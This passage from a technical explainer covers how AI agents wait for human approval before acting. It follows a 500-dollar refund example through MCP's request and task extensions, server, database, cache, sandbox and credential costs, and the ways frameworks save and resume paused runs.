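*Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026) proposed to end this. According to the paper, an operator can connect the copies through shared storage, but that adds cost and another component whose failure stops everything. The operator must also decide when to delete old questions, because deleting them early saves storage but gives users less time to respond. Alternatively, the operator can set the load balancer to send the tool call and the answer to the same copy, but the state is lost if that copy fails. Both approaches keep a stream open, which some environments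 can't support, and keep the tool in memory for an answer that may take "days or months, or maybe even never". The paper reports that many remote servers made little or no use of such questions because of these difficulties, and uses this to justify a change that breaks older software.

The version of 28 July 2026 adopted the proposal. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the refund would go as follows:

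1. The agent's program calls the refund tool.
2. The service returns a result of the type `input_required`, which contains the question and can include a block of saved state. This ends the call.
3. The agent's program puts the question to a person and keeps the state block without reading or changing it.
4. When the answer arrives, the program calls the tool again under a new request ID, with the answer and the state block attached. Any copy of the service can now finish the work.

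No connection stays open between the second step and the fourth, and the service doesn't need to store the question. The protocol's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), quotes a product head at the database company Supabase, who expects to use the method to confirm a new project's cost or a query that would delete data. Such questions had been difficult to support because Supabase's service keeps no state between requests. This is a supporter's comment in a launch post, but it describes the same obstacle as the proposal.

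The new method still leaves the shop with several decisions to make. The protocol describes asking the user, but in a support chat the user is the customer, who wants the refund, so the agent's program has to send the question to the team lead instead. The service should also give the state block a short expiry time to keep anyone from reusing it later, but with an expiry of one hour it would reject an answer that came after a weekend. Because the block passes through the client, the service has to check that nobody has altered it. Even a valid block could come back twice, so the service has to keep its own record of completed refunds to avoid issuing the same 500-dollar refund again.

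For work that continues in the background, the protocol has a separate extension called Tasks. Its first version, in 2025, let a server return an identifier instead of a finished result, but it failed when a task had to ask the user a question. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) calls the old method for fetching results "a blocking trap". When a client learned that a task needed input, it had to call this method to receive the question, and the call then stayed open until the entire task was complete. In the new version, the client polls for the task's status, finds any open questions in the reply and sends the answers in a separate short request.

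Several rules in the extension address the failures described above. The server must store a task durably before returning its identifier. Each question has a key that the server can't reuse for another question in that task, so a client can avoid showing the team lead the same question after every poll. The server should also ignore answers to questions that already have one. But a request to cancel a task does not guarantee that the work stops. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* lets the server set a lifetime after which it may discard the task, and uses one hour in an example. If the server discarded the task after an hour, the 14% of answers that take longer in the exponential pattern would come too late.

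Tasks also need storage that the simpler method doesn't. The client must include the task's identifier in a header so that load balancers can send each poll to the copy of the server that holds the task. The protocol no longer ties a client to one server, but a task can still depend on one copy unless the developer stores its state where every copy can reach it.

Older software will remain in use for some time. On the day of the release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said support was still rolling out across the company's products. A company that adopts the new version should therefore check what its client does during the wait. The extension recommends that clients save task identifiers in durable storage so that they can resume polling after a crash. A client that keeps the identifier only in memory no longer needs an open connection, but it must keep its process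 running until the team lead answers.

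## What a waiting agent keeps occupied

If the shop raises every timeout on the path, the refund request can wait through lunch. The run does no work during that hour, but it still occupies a worker, several connections and perhaps a database lock. Holding some of these uses almost no resources, but holding others can stop the support chat for customers who didn't ask for a refund.

### Workers and connections

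A server usually has a fixed number of workers, processes or threads that each handle one task at a time. In a blocking approval, the run keeps its worker until the answer comes. If the shop has 50 workers and each run that needs approval holds one for 30 minutes, the pool can finish at most 100 of these runs an hour. By Little's law, 200 approval requests an hour would mean an average of 100 waiting runs, so the shop would need twice as many workers for the refunds alone.

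Work that needs no approval queues behind the refunds, so a customer who asks about opening hours has to wait until team leads have answered other people's refund requests. Suppose the shop receives 2,000 conversations an hour, of which 200 are refunds and 1,800 are simple questions that take 20 seconds each. The simple questions alone would keep ten workers busy. But if they share a first-come, first-served queue with the refunds, the 50 workers can finish about 900 conversations an hour, less than half the total, even though only one conversation in ten needs approval.

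When waiting agents exhaust the worker pool, the queue grows while the servers' processors are almost idle. Many companies use software that adds servers when processor load rises, but waiting uses hardly any processor time, so the software adds none. It may even shut down a server that looks underused, along with the runs waiting on it. The time each worker has spent on its current task is a better measure, because in an exhausted pool most workers have been on a single call for many minutes.

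The pool can also block the answers that would free it. When the team lead presses "yes" in her chat application, the shop receives a new request, which a worker has to read. If the same 50 workers run the agents and read the answers, and all 50 are waiting for approval, none is free to read one. Even if every team lead has answered, nothing moves until a run fails or times out. The shop raised its timeouts, which makes this deadlock last longer. Reserving a few workers for incoming answers prevents it.

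A separate pool for runs that need approval protects the simple questions, though that pool still fills up at the same rate. Asynchronous code helps more because one process can hold thousands of waiting runs, each using little memory, but a crash or restart loses all of them at once. Waiting runs also hold on to any other resources they have opened.

A waiting agent often keeps a database connection open. In PostgreSQL, a connection that is idle outside any transaction still takes up a connection slot, a server process and some memory, as *All Your GUCs in a Row: idle_session_timeout* explains. PostgreSQL typically accepts 100 connections by default, so the shop's 100 waiting runs could use them all, and the next program to connect would get a "too many clients" error. An operator can set PostgreSQL to close idle connections, but a waiting run would then have no connection when approval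 arrives. It is simpler for the program to release the connection before asking for approval and open a new one afterwards.

### Open transactions

An idle connection does far more harm in the middle of a transaction, a group of database changes that takes effect as a whole or not at all. Suppose a developer wants to prevent anyone else from changing order 1182 during the refund. The program opens a transaction, locks the order's record, asks the team lead for approval, and commits the changes (makes them permanent) only after the payment. The lock would normally last milliseconds, but now it lasts until she returns from lunch and answers. If a colleague tries to record a replacement armchair on the same order in the meantime, his screen freezes.

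PostgreSQL labels such a connection "idle in transaction". postgresqlco.nf's *idle_in_transaction_session_timeout*, which carries the documentation for the setting that limits this state, gives two reasons to use it. An idle transaction can hold locks, and it can delay clean-up. When a program changes a row, PostgreSQL writes a new version and keeps the old one for any transaction that might still need it. A process called vacuum later removes the old versions. An open transaction can prevent vacuum from removing recently outdated versions, even if it holds no significant locks, so the tables grow.

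At PostgreSQL's default isolation level, a transaction that has only read data keeps its locks but doesn't delay vacuum's clean-up between statements, according to *All Your GUCs in a Row: idle_in_transaction_session_timeout*. But forgotten transactions have usually written something, the article adds. Vacuum then can't remove any row in the database that went out of use after the transaction began, including rows unrelated to the agent's order. The tables swell over hours, and over days a busy database can get closer to running out of transaction numbers, at which point it stops accepting changes.

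Locks can also delay work on other orders. Even reading a table takes a weak lock on it. If a refund that has been waiting since noon still holds such a lock and a developer tries to add a column, the change has to wait for the refund, and later queries on the table wait behind the change. The developer may wrongly blame the new column for the delay.

AWS flags a connection to its hosted PostgreSQL once it has been idle in a transaction for more than 1,800 seconds. The shop's assumed mean wait is also 1,800 seconds, and if waits are exponentially distributed, 37% of approvals would take longer. PostgreSQL's own timeout for this state is off by default. If an operator turns it on, the database ends the connection and rolls back the transaction, with the message "terminating connection due to idle-in-transaction timeout", as Bytebase's *postgres timeout* describes. This releases the locks but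 can leave the refund half done, because the waiting program may not detect the lost connection until it next uses the database. If it pays the 500 dollars before trying to commit, the payment goes through but the order record shows no refund.

The problem is much older than AI agents. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), the classic account of long-lived transactions, lists pauses for user input among their causes. Such a transaction delays every other transaction that needs the same records, and the longer it lasts, the more likely a crash is to interrupt it. Garcia-Molina and Salem argued that no general cure exists as long as the whole task has to be one transaction. A database could use a mechanism other than locks, but it would still have to delay other transactions for a long time or abort many of them.

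They proposed splitting the task into a saga, a series of short transactions that each commit separately. Each step has a compensating transaction that reverses its effect if the task can't be finished. In their example, a customer books seats on several flights and pauses to think after each one. The program commits each booking at once, so other customers can book seats on the same flight during the pause. If the customer gives up, the program cancels the bookings by subtracting one from each flight's current number of reservations. It can't restore the old number, since other people may have booked in the meantime.

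For the refund, the first short transaction would mark order 1182 as "refund under review" and commit. No transaction is open while the team lead is at lunch. When she answers, the program opens another short transaction to record her decision and, if she refuses, remove the mark. However, other programs can see and change the order during the wait. The colleague with the replacement armchair can see that a refund is under review, which he could not have learned from a frozen screen, but the database does not stop him from sending the chair anyway.

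### Deadlock through two approvers

In an ordinary database deadlock, two transactions each hold a lock that the other needs, so neither can finish. PostgreSQL detects these deadlocks and cancels one of the transactions. It can't detect a deadlock that depends on a task waiting for a person, because it has no record of that wait.

Suppose the shop has a second agent that arranges replacements. The refund run has locked order 1182 and asked the team lead for approval. Before she approves the 500-dollar refund, she wants to know whether the customer is getting a new armchair. Meanwhile, the replacement run has reserved the last armchair in stock and asked the warehouse manager for approval. He won't ship it until the order shows whether the customer is getting a refund. Each is waiting for the run that the other has to approve. Both database connections are idle and neither is waiting for a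 lock, so the database finds no deadlock.

tianpan.co's *The Multi-Agent Deadlock That Hangs on Two Calendars* tells a similar story, in which two agents wait on two reviewers for nineteen hours until a customer complains. It is an illustration and not a documented incident. The article relates it to the four conditions for deadlock that computer scientists set out in 1971:

- Only one task can use the resource at a time (the order, or the last armchair).
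- Each task keeps what it has while it waits for more.
- Nothing can take the resource away from a waiting task.
- The waits form a circle.

The fourth condition for deadlock arises only if the two decisions depend on each other, so the article overstates the case when it says that any system of several agents with approval queues meets all four conditions by default. Two unrelated refunds can wait all weekend without deadlock. But a designer who sees only one agent may not know that its decisions depend on another agent's, and each approver sees only one question.

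Removing any one of these conditions prevents the deadlock. The run can release what it holds before it asks for approval, or the reservation on the armchair can expire after an hour. The best option in this case is for the shop to send both questions to one person as a single choice between a refund and a replacement. Saving the run and ending its process does not help by itself, because a "refund under review" mark in the database can still block the replacement, as a lock would, until some program removes it.

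### Model memory

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes intermediate results and keeps them in the KV cache so it can produce the next token without processing all the earlier text again. The cache normally sits in the memory of the GPUs, the processors that run the model, and that memory is scarce. A company that runs its own model has to decide what to do with an agent's cache while the agent waits for approval.

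Choi and Joshi measured how much memory this choice takes. They started with 2,624 recorded runs from a benchmark in which agents handle retail and airline customers. They kept the 2,161 runs in which the agent was about to change a database, and cut each one off just before its first change, where it would wait for approval. The median run contained 8,400 tokens, of which 5,400 were instructions shared by all the runs. A server needs only one copy of the shared part, so each paused run added about 3,000 tokens, or 0.98 gigabytes of cache for the model they used, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They used a single server with four Nvidia H100 GPUs.

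Under memory pressure, the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, discards the caches of paused runs. Choi and Joshi modified vLLM so that it could not discard them, and loaded the server with 48 active clients. With 72 paused contexts in GPU memory, the server completed 41% fewer requests for the active clients. A team that runs unmodified vLLM would not see this loss, but its paused runs would resume more slowly. The first token of the next response took 687 to 705 milliseconds after the server had discarded the cache, and 66 to 75 milliseconds when the cache was still in place.

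After a wait of half an hour, nobody will notice an extra 0.6 seconds. The processing time does matter to the server, since it could have spent it on other requests. Choi and Joshi therefore express both costs in GPU-seconds, the work that one GPU can do in a second:

cost = holding cost per second × length of wait + cost of resuming

A paused run can leave its cache in GPU memory, move it to the server's ordinary memory (host memory), or discard it and recompute it later. The holding and resuming costs below come from their measurements and allowances. The last column applies the formula to a 30-minute wait.

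| Where the cache goes | Holding cost per second | Cost of resuming | Cost of a 30-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 0.0176 | 0 | 31.7 GPU-seconds |
| Host memory, with room to spare | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 GPU-seconds |
| Discarded | 0 | 1.91 | 1.91 GPU-seconds |

Moving the cache to host memory uses less GPU time than leaving it on the GPU if the wait exceeds 0.02 / 0.0176, or about 1.1 seconds. Discarding it uses less than leaving it after about 109 seconds. The 1.1-second figure assumes the transfer takes 0.02 GPU-seconds, which Choi and Joshi chose because the copying can overlap with other work. If the transfer occupied all four GPUs throughout, the threshold would be about 11 seconds. In either case, a program that is about to ask a person should move the cache immediately.

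Host memory can fill up too, and then keeping one run's cache forces another run to recompute its own. Choi and Joshi add a penalty for holding a cache in host memory, which rises with the rate of new requests, and use it to calculate when the server should discard the cache. At twice the request rate that fills the memory, the limit is just under 30 minutes, and at three times, it is just under 15.

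A time limit on keeping caches helps only with some patterns of waiting. With exponential waits, an older cache is as likely to be needed soon as a newer one, so discarding it gains nothing. If half the answers are quick and half are slow, a run still waiting after 30 minutes is probably one of the slow ones. Before the server starts work, the researchers' controller, a program that manages the caches, uses a sample of waits to compare keeping caches indefinitely with applying a time limit, then adopts the more efficient policy. It kept caches indefinitely for the lognormal and exponential patterns and used the time limit for the mixed pattern.

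At twice the rate that fills host memory, the controller completed 23 to 51% more active requests than vLLM did with or without host memory. It also completed 22 to 29% more than MORI and 41 to 52% more than Continuum, two systems designed for pauses of a few seconds. Adding memory alone did little. With 380 gigabytes of host memory, vLLM still had the cache ready for at most 0.6% of resuming runs, because it discards the caches that have gone unused longest, which soon include those of runs awaiting approval. Keeping more caches did not always lead to more completed requests. With the mixed pattern, the controller completed more requests than MORI, although it kept 17.6% of caches and MORI kept 21.9%.

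These gains are less certain than the measured effect of holding a cache. The waits were artificial, a language model played the customers who approved the requests, and all the tests used one family of models. MORI has no public code, so Choi and Joshi built their own version of its policy. The public version of Continuum lacks the part that estimates how long a pause will last. They also have no data from a real deployment on how often requests fill host memory. In their simulations, the controller did no better than keeping every cache in host memory when the request rate was too low to fill it. In the earlier calculation, host memory filled at 850 requests an hour, more than four times the shop's 200, so a shop of this size would need only the simple rule of keeping every cache there.

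### Prompt caches on hosted models

A company that pays a provider for access to a model doesn't manage GPU memory. The provider keeps the cache for a limited time and charges less for text that is still in it. This service is called prompt caching. The limits below come from Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, OpenAI's caching guide and a copy of Google's page that Tech Dev Notes (2026) made in June 2026.

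| Provider | Standard lifetime | Longer option |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 minutes, restarted by each use | 1 hour |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes | At least 12 hours |
| OpenAI, earlier models, in memory | Usually 5 to 10 minutes without use, at most 1 hour | Up to 24 hours on some models, usually about 30 minutes |
| Google Gemini, explicit caching | 1 hour | Set by the developer |

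Google also caches text automatically on recent models but, according to its *Context caching*, doesn't guarantee savings. Microsoft's *prompt caching* describes how cached data with the longest lifetimes moves from GPU memory to local storage when GPU memory is full. Choi and Joshi similarly move cached data to host memory.

When the cache has expired, the request still works and the model receives the same text, but the shop pays more. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists 20 cents per million tokens for reading from the cache with Claude Opus 5.5, and five dollars for writing to it with the five-minute lifetime. For a run of 8,400 tokens, a hit costs about 0.2 cents and a miss 4.2 cents. If all 200 of the shop's gated runs missed, the extra cost would be about eight dollars an hour. For a coding agent with 500,000 tokens of history, a hit would cost ten cents and a miss $2.50. A miss also adds a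 slight delay, since caching can cut the time to the first token by up to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*.

The one-hour cache lifetime saves money only when an answer arrives after five minutes but within the hour. On Claude Opus 5.5, writing a token to the cache costs 2 times the normal input price with the one-hour lifetime and 1.25 times with the five-minute lifetime, a difference of 0.75. When an answer arrives in that period, the program pays 0.05 times the normal price to read the token instead of 1.25 to write it again, which saves 1.2. The one-hour lifetime therefore saves money overall if more than 62.5% of answers arrive in that period. In the exponential pattern 71% do, but in the pattern of half quick and half slow answers only about a third do.

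Some developers might keep a five-minute cache from expiring by sending a small request every few minutes. For the 8,400-token run, doing this for half an hour costs about a cent, which is less than a cache miss. But over a 62-hour weekend it costs about $1.25, thirty times the cost of the miss it prevents, and a program has to keep running to send the requests.

If the cache expires during the wait, the provider reports fewer cached tokens for the first request after the approval. If the number drops even when the person answers quickly, the program is probably changing the beginning of the prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI require an exact match from the start of the prompt, so a program that writes the time of approval into its opening instructions loses the cache for everything after it. Adding the decision at the end of the prompt avoids this.

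### Idle sandboxes

Agents that run code or edit files often work in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they can't endanger other systems. The support agent might use one to compare the photograph of the broken leg with earlier complaints. The sandbox sits idle during an approval, and providers differ in how they treat this idle time.

Anthropic's service for hosted agents charges eight cents an hour while a session is running and nothing while it waits for someone to confirm a tool call. If a provider charged that rate for idle time as well, one refund left waiting over a 62-hour weekend would cost about five dollars. An average of 100 waiting sandboxes would cost eight dollars an hour, or $5,760 over a 30-day month. The shop should check whether its provider bills for running time or for as long as the sandbox exists. If it bills for as long as the sandbox exists, longer waits will raise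 the bill even when the number of runs stays the same.

Other services stop the sandbox. Amazon's AgentCore ends a session by default after 15 minutes without activity, and in the exponential pattern 61% of answers would arrive later than that. The approval may still be valid, but any programs running in the sandbox and files stored only there are gone. The next step then fails with a missing-file error, which is hard to trace to the approval without checking how long the wait lasted. Having the agent report that it is busy would only postpone the shutdown and keep an idle machine occupied. Copying the needed files to durable storage before asking for approval is safer, and some platforms can save the whole machine as a snapshot.

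### Credentials that expire

To show that it is allowed to act, the refund program sends the payment service an access token, a piece of text that works like a temporary pass. Services make these tokens expire so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Suppose the token lasts an hour. The program obtains it at 11:55, asks the team lead for approval at noon, and gets it at 1:10. The payment service rejects the refund because the token expired at 12:55.

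Tests with quick answers don't reveal this fault. In production, short waits succeed and long ones fail, typically with HTTP status 401, which means the service doesn't accept the caller's credentials. In the exponential pattern, 14% of answers take longer than an hour. The team lead has approved the refund and may think it is done. If the program passes the error to the model as an ordinary failed tool call, the model may propose the refund again, and she is asked to approve it a second time.

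The program should obtain the token after approval, just before it calls the payment service. The saved state should then contain only the name of the account to use, which also keeps a working token out of the database where the shop stores paused runs. A token that lasts all weekend would also prevent the error, but it would give a thief more time to use it.

A new access token is sometimes hard to get. If the agent acts through an employee's own account, the program may hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens. If the refresh token expires or an administrator cancels it, the employee has to sign in again. Where this is likely, the program should check that it can still get an access token before it asks for approval, so that the team lead doesn't approve a refund that the shop can't pay. A new token only lets the program call the payment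 service, so the program should check separately that the approval still holds.

Links can expire in the same way. Many storage services provide temporary links to private files. If the approval message links to the photograph of the armchair and the link lasts an hour, a team lead who opens the message more than an hour later can't see the damage she has to judge. The program should create the link when she opens the question.

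## Saving a run so that its process can stop

Saving the run and stopping its process while the team lead is away avoids most of these problems. When she answers, a new process, possibly on another machine, has to finish the refund using only what the first process saved.

### What a run consists of at the gate

| Part of the run | In the refund example | Common way to lose it | What happens on resume |
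|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Messages, the order record, earlier tool results | The program keeps it only in memory | The agent asks the customer for the order number again |
| Pending call with its exact arguments | Refund, order 1182, 500 dollars | The program saves only the conversation | The model proposes a new call, perhaps for a different sum |
| Position in the program | After the proposal and before the payment, with counters and other variables | The program saves its data but not the step it had reached | The run starts from the top and asks for approval again |
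| Workspace files | The photograph and the agent's notes on it | The sandbox ends | A missing-file error, or an older copy of a file |
| Running processes | An image-comparison service that the agent started | The machine restarts | "Connection refused", although the conversation records the service as running |
| Identifiers held by outside services | The chat message's number, the payment service's reference | The program crashes before saving them | The program can't match the answer to the run, or find a payment it started |
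| Versions of code, prompt, model and tools | The refund tool as of Friday's release | Nobody records them | An old call meets a changed tool |

Losing a pending call is harder to notice than losing the conversation, because the run can still appear to succeed. Suppose the shop saves the conversation and a note that the team lead approved, but not the call itself. The new process prompts the model to continue, the model proposes 550 dollars because it now includes the delivery charge, and the code pays because it finds an approval for this run. The program should save the proposed call with its arguments and, after approval, run that saved call without prompting the model again.

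A team can also lose all of its saved state at once. LangGraph includes a component that keeps checkpoints in memory, which LangChain's *Checkpointers* recommends for experimentation. It works in tests that never restart the process, but the first restart in production deletes every waiting run. Even with a database, if the process crashes before the first checkpoint reaches storage, the run looks the same as one that never started. For developers who need to tell the two apart, LangChain suggests recording each accepted request in their own database before starting the agent.

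Developers should keep access tokens and other secrets out of the data they attach to a run. OpenAI warns that its software saves this data with the rest of the run's state, and that replacing the data when the run resumes does not remove it from the copy already stored.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems that save and restore agents, and groups them by what they save. Some save framework state, meaning the conversation, intermediate results and pending steps that the agent's own software manages. Some save the workspace, usually a coding agent's project files. Others save the whole machine, including its memory and running processes. None of the 12 can restore the state of outside services, such as the payment service's records.

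### A serialised run object

To serialise data is to turn it from objects in a program's memory into text that another process can read. OpenAI's Agents SDK, the company's software for building agents, can serialise a paused run as a single object. For the refund, this works as follows:

1. The model proposes the refund, and the software holds the call because nobody has approved it yet.
2. The run returns to the application with a list of pending calls, each with the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments. As OpenAI's *Results and state* explains, the final answer can be empty at this point because the run hasn't finished.
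3. The application converts the result into a run state, turns that into text and stores it in a database under the question's identifier.
4. The application sends the question to the team lead, and the process ends or takes up other work.
5. When she answers, a new process loads the text, marks the call as approved or rejected, and passes the state back to the software with the original agent.
6. The run continues from the pending call and may pause again at another gate.

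The program should save the state before it sends the question. If it sends the question first and crashes before saving, the team lead can approve a refund for a run that no longer exists.

The saved text includes the decisions so far, the inputs of pending tools and the state of any agents working under the main one. It does not include the agent's code, so the new process has to supply the agent definition. The JavaScript version finds each agent by its name, so OpenAI requires unique names and raises an error for duplicates. Decisions that apply to every later call of a tool are also saved, so if the team lead chose "always approve" for refunds in this run, that choice still holds after the weekend.

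The example code in OpenAI's guide saves the state to a file and reads it back within the same process, but it takes the list of pending calls from the result still in memory. If a developer copies this code into a program that exits after saving, that result will be gone when the program restarts. Killing the process between saving and loading is a simple way to test for this kind of mistake.

### A checkpoint after each step

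With a run object, the application saves the run when it pauses. LangGraph normally saves it after every step, which also protects the work done before the gate. The developer writes the task as a graph of nodes, each of which does one piece of work, such as calling the model or paying the refund. LangGraph runs the nodes in rounds called super-steps, and several nodes can run in parallel within one round. The refund would go like this:

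1. The application starts the graph with a thread identifier, such as "refund-1182", and a connection to a database for checkpoints.
2. After each super-step, LangGraph saves the values in the graph's state and the names of the nodes to run next. A graph of two nodes in sequence produces four checkpoints, because LangGraph also saves one before and one after it reads the input.
3. The approval node interrupts the run. LangGraph saves the interruption with the state, and the process can end.
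4. When the team lead answers, another process calls the graph with the same thread identifier and her answer.
5. LangGraph loads the latest checkpoint and runs the approval node again from its beginning. This time the interruption returns her answer, and the graph moves on to the payment node.

Because the node restarts from its beginning, any code before the interruption runs twice, which can repeat side effects. The node's local variables are also lost unless the developer has saved them in the graph's state.

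LangGraph uses the thread identifier to find the saved state, but the identifier alone doesn't make it resume the run. If the customer writes "any news?" during the wait and the application passes this to the same thread as ordinary input, LangGraph treats it as new work. The application therefore has to distinguish the customer's messages from the team lead's answer.

Developers can choose when LangGraph writes its checkpoints. In "exit" mode it writes only when the run finishes, fails or pauses for a person. That is enough to save the run during the wait, but a crash before that pause loses all the earlier steps. In "async" mode it writes while the next step runs, with a small risk of losing the latest checkpoint. In "sync" mode, the Python version finishes each write before the next step starts, but the JavaScript version, according to LangChain, waits for unfinished writes only at the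 end of the run, so a crash can still lose recent steps.

By default, every checkpoint contains the full conversation so far. If each step adds 4 kilobytes, a run of 10 steps stores 220 kilobytes in total, and a run of 100 steps stores about 20 megabytes, although its final conversation takes up only 400 kilobytes. A newer option stores only the changes, but it is still in beta. Wu and colleagues point out that LangGraph also sets no default limit on how long it keeps old checkpoints. The shop therefore has to delete them itself.

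### A recorded history with replay

The third method, called durable execution, records each completed step of a run. If the process stops, another can use the record to rebuild the program's state and continue. Vendors including Temporal, Restate and DBOS sell or publish software for durable execution, and Amazon offers it for its Lambda functions.

In Temporal, the code that coordinates the task is called a workflow, and each step that contacts the outside world, such as a model call or a payment, is called an activity. A separate service keeps the event history, an ordered list of everything that has happened in the run. At the moment the team lead answers, the history of the refund would contain roughly these events:

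1. The run started with the customer's message.
2. A model call returned "refund, order 1182, 500 dollars".
3. A notification step sent question 71 to the team lead.
4. A three-day timer started.
5. A yes to question 71 arrived.

The process that sent the question may have ended long ago. Temporal gives the whole history to any available process running the shop's workflow code, and that process starts the code again from the first line. When the code reaches the model call and the notification step, it receives their recorded results without contacting the model or sending the notification again. It then reaches the wait, finds the yes in the history and goes on to the payment, which is the first step that actually runs. This method, called replay, restores ordinary variables and the program's position, so the developer doesn't have to list what to save.

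### Temporal's approval pattern

Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* builds an approval gate from four parts. Adapted to the refund, it looks like this:

```
when a signal delivers a decision:
    if decision.request_id == pending_request_id:
        current_decision = decision

workflow:
    proposal = recorded step: ask_model(history)
    current_decision = none
    pending_request_id = new identifier
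    recorded step: notify(team_lead, pending_request_id, proposal)
    wait until current_decision is set, for at most 3 days
    if the time ran out:
        stop without paying
    if current_decision is "yes":
        recorded step: run_tool(proposal)
```

The request identifier ties an answer to one proposal. Without it, a late yes to an earlier proposal could approve the current one. The program has to set the identifier before it sends the notification, because otherwise it would ignore an answer that arrived before the identifier was set.

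A signal is a message from outside to a running workflow. The team lead's approval page sends one with her decision. If the identifier matches, the signal handler stores the decision in a variable, but it does not pay the refund. The main part of the workflow decides what to do next.

The wait condition pauses the run until `current_decision` holds any decision, so a run with several approval gates has to clear the variable before each question. Otherwise, approving the refund would also approve the voucher.

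The durable timer limits the wait to three days. Temporal keeps the deadline in its own storage, so the timer keeps running while the shop's servers restart. In Temporal's sample, if no one answers, the workflow ends without carrying out the action, which is the safe outcome. But the sample waits only five minutes by default, which is too short for 85% of the answers in the exponential pattern.

### Why replay needs deterministic code

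Replay works only if the workflow is deterministic, which Temporal defines as always producing the same commands in the same order from the same input. During replay, Temporal compares the commands the code issues, such as starting a step or setting a timer, with the recorded ones. If they differ, the replay can't continue, according to Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK*.

Suppose the workflow reads the server's clock and sends questions to the team lead before 5 p.m. and to a night desk afterwards. The run sends the team lead a question at noon. She answers at 7 p.m., and a new process replays the code. The code now tries to notify the night desk, but the history contains a notification to the team lead. This mismatch stops the refund with an error, even though she approved it. Generating the request identifier with an ordinary random function also causes trouble, because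 the replay generates a new identifier and the handler ignores her answer. The program has to get the time and the identifier in a recorded step or through functions the vendor provides for this purpose.

Model calls are among the least predictable steps in an agent. Wu and colleagues restored a checkpoint in each of 1,735 runs and repeated the later steps up to three times under unchanged conditions. In 67.7% of the runs, at least one repetition diverged in a way that mattered to the task. Restoring the whole machine did not prevent this, since half of the runs on E2B, a service that saves entire sandboxes, also diverged. If the refund workflow called the model outside a recorded step, a replay could generate a new proposal and pair it with the old approval. The shop would also pay for the model call again on every replay.

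The other products apply the same idea with different commands. In Restate, the program creates a "durable promise", a saved placeholder for a value that will arrive later, and sends its identifier to the approver. In the vendor's example, the agent suspends after about a minute, and a three-hour limit resumes with the correct time remaining after a restart. The example evaluates insurance claims, and two of its details would not suit the refund. The rule that claims above 1,000 need approval is in the model's instructions, which the model can fail to follow. If nobody answers in time, the tool returns a message that instructs the model to evaluate the claim itself.

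DBOS is a library that stores its records in the application's own database. According to DBOS's *Reliable Human-in-the-Loop*, these records include the deadline and the answer, and once the program has successfully sent an answer, the waiting agent is certain to receive it. The program can also publish each agent's status, such as "pending approval", and the shop can use these statuses to build an inbox for its team leads.

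A durable Lambda function can run past the usual 15-minute limit by stopping at a callback and continuing later. Agawane, in *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow*, describes an approval step that waits up to 24 hours, using no computing time, and then rejects the request. A refund request made on Friday evening would therefore expire before the team lead returned on Monday.

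### A machine snapshot

Some runs depend on files and running programs that none of these records contain. A snapshot saves the machine as a whole. E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, offers this through two commands that Wu and colleagues describe:

1. The application asks for a snapshot of a running sandbox.
2. E2B pauses the sandbox briefly and copies its files and memory, including running processes and the data they have loaded.
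3. The original sandbox continues to run, so the application has to stop it to avoid paying for the wait.
4. After the yes, the application creates a new sandbox from the snapshot, and the processes continue from where they were.

The agent's code needs few changes because the processes don't need their own code for saving state. But the snapshot covers only what was on the machine. If the agent loop runs on the shop's server and uses the sandbox only for its tools, the shop has to save the loop separately. A connection from the sandbox to a database is lost because the snapshot doesn't include the database's end. Any access token in memory is saved, so the snapshot has to be kept secret. One snapshot can also start any number of sandboxes, so delivering the same approval twice could start two copies of the run, each about to pay the refund.

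### What each method covers and costs

| Method | Saves | Leaves out | Main cost | What the programmer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serialised run object | Conversation, pending call, decisions | Files, processes, code | One record per pause | Store the object, match the answer to it and supply the same agent on resume |
| Checkpoint after each step | The graph's state and the next node | Files, processes, variables inside a node | A copy of the state at every step | Divide the task into nodes that can safely restart |
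| Recorded history | Results of steps, signals, timers | Files, processes, code | A service or database for the history, and time to replay it | Write deterministic code and put every outside contact in a recorded step |
| Machine snapshot | Files, memory, processes | Outside services and anything on other machines | Storage for a whole machine | Decide when to take a snapshot, stop the original and delete old copies |

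The text of an 8,400-token conversation takes up roughly 34 kilobytes, while a snapshot of a sandbox with 4 gigabytes of data in memory could take up several gigabytes. For 100 waiting runs, the text would total a few megabytes and the snapshots could total hundreds of gigabytes.

Any of the first three methods can save the support agent's refund run, as long as the agent copies the photograph to durable storage. A coding agent that has spent an hour installing software and editing files also needs its workspace saved, so the shop has to combine two methods.

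### Missing and inconsistent state

A combination of methods can fail even if each one restores exactly what it saved. Wu and colleagues distinguish two such failures. State is missing if the checkpoint leaves out a part that the resumed run needs. That part may be older than the rest because the system rebuilt it from a template, or newer because it kept changing during the wait. State is inconsistent if the checkpoint contains every part but saved them at different moments, so one part reflects an event whose cause is absent from another.

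In one of their examples of missing state, an agent checks a configuration file and records that it is valid. The machine then crashes and loses the file. A new process restores the record and rebuilds the file from its original template, and the agent deploys the rebuilt file without checking it. In an example of inconsistent state, an agent repairs a faulty program, tests it and notes that the tests passed. The system then restores the conversation from after the tests but the files from before the repair, so the agent submits the faulty program with the repaired version's test result.

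To measure how often this happens, the researchers ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. Most tasks involved terminal commands, and others used databases or a simulated household. After each run finished, the researchers restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own mechanism and looked for mismatches that could change the task's outcome. The percentages for each system are calculated from its counts.

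| System | What it saves | Runs with missing state | Runs with inconsistent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework state | 86% | 0% |
| CrewAI (software for teams of agents) | Framework state | 95% | 0% |
| Hermes (a general-purpose agent) | Workspace | 73% | 69% |
| Cline (a coding agent) | Workspace | 82% | 72% |
| E2B | Whole machine | 0% | 0% |
| All five | | 67% | 28% |

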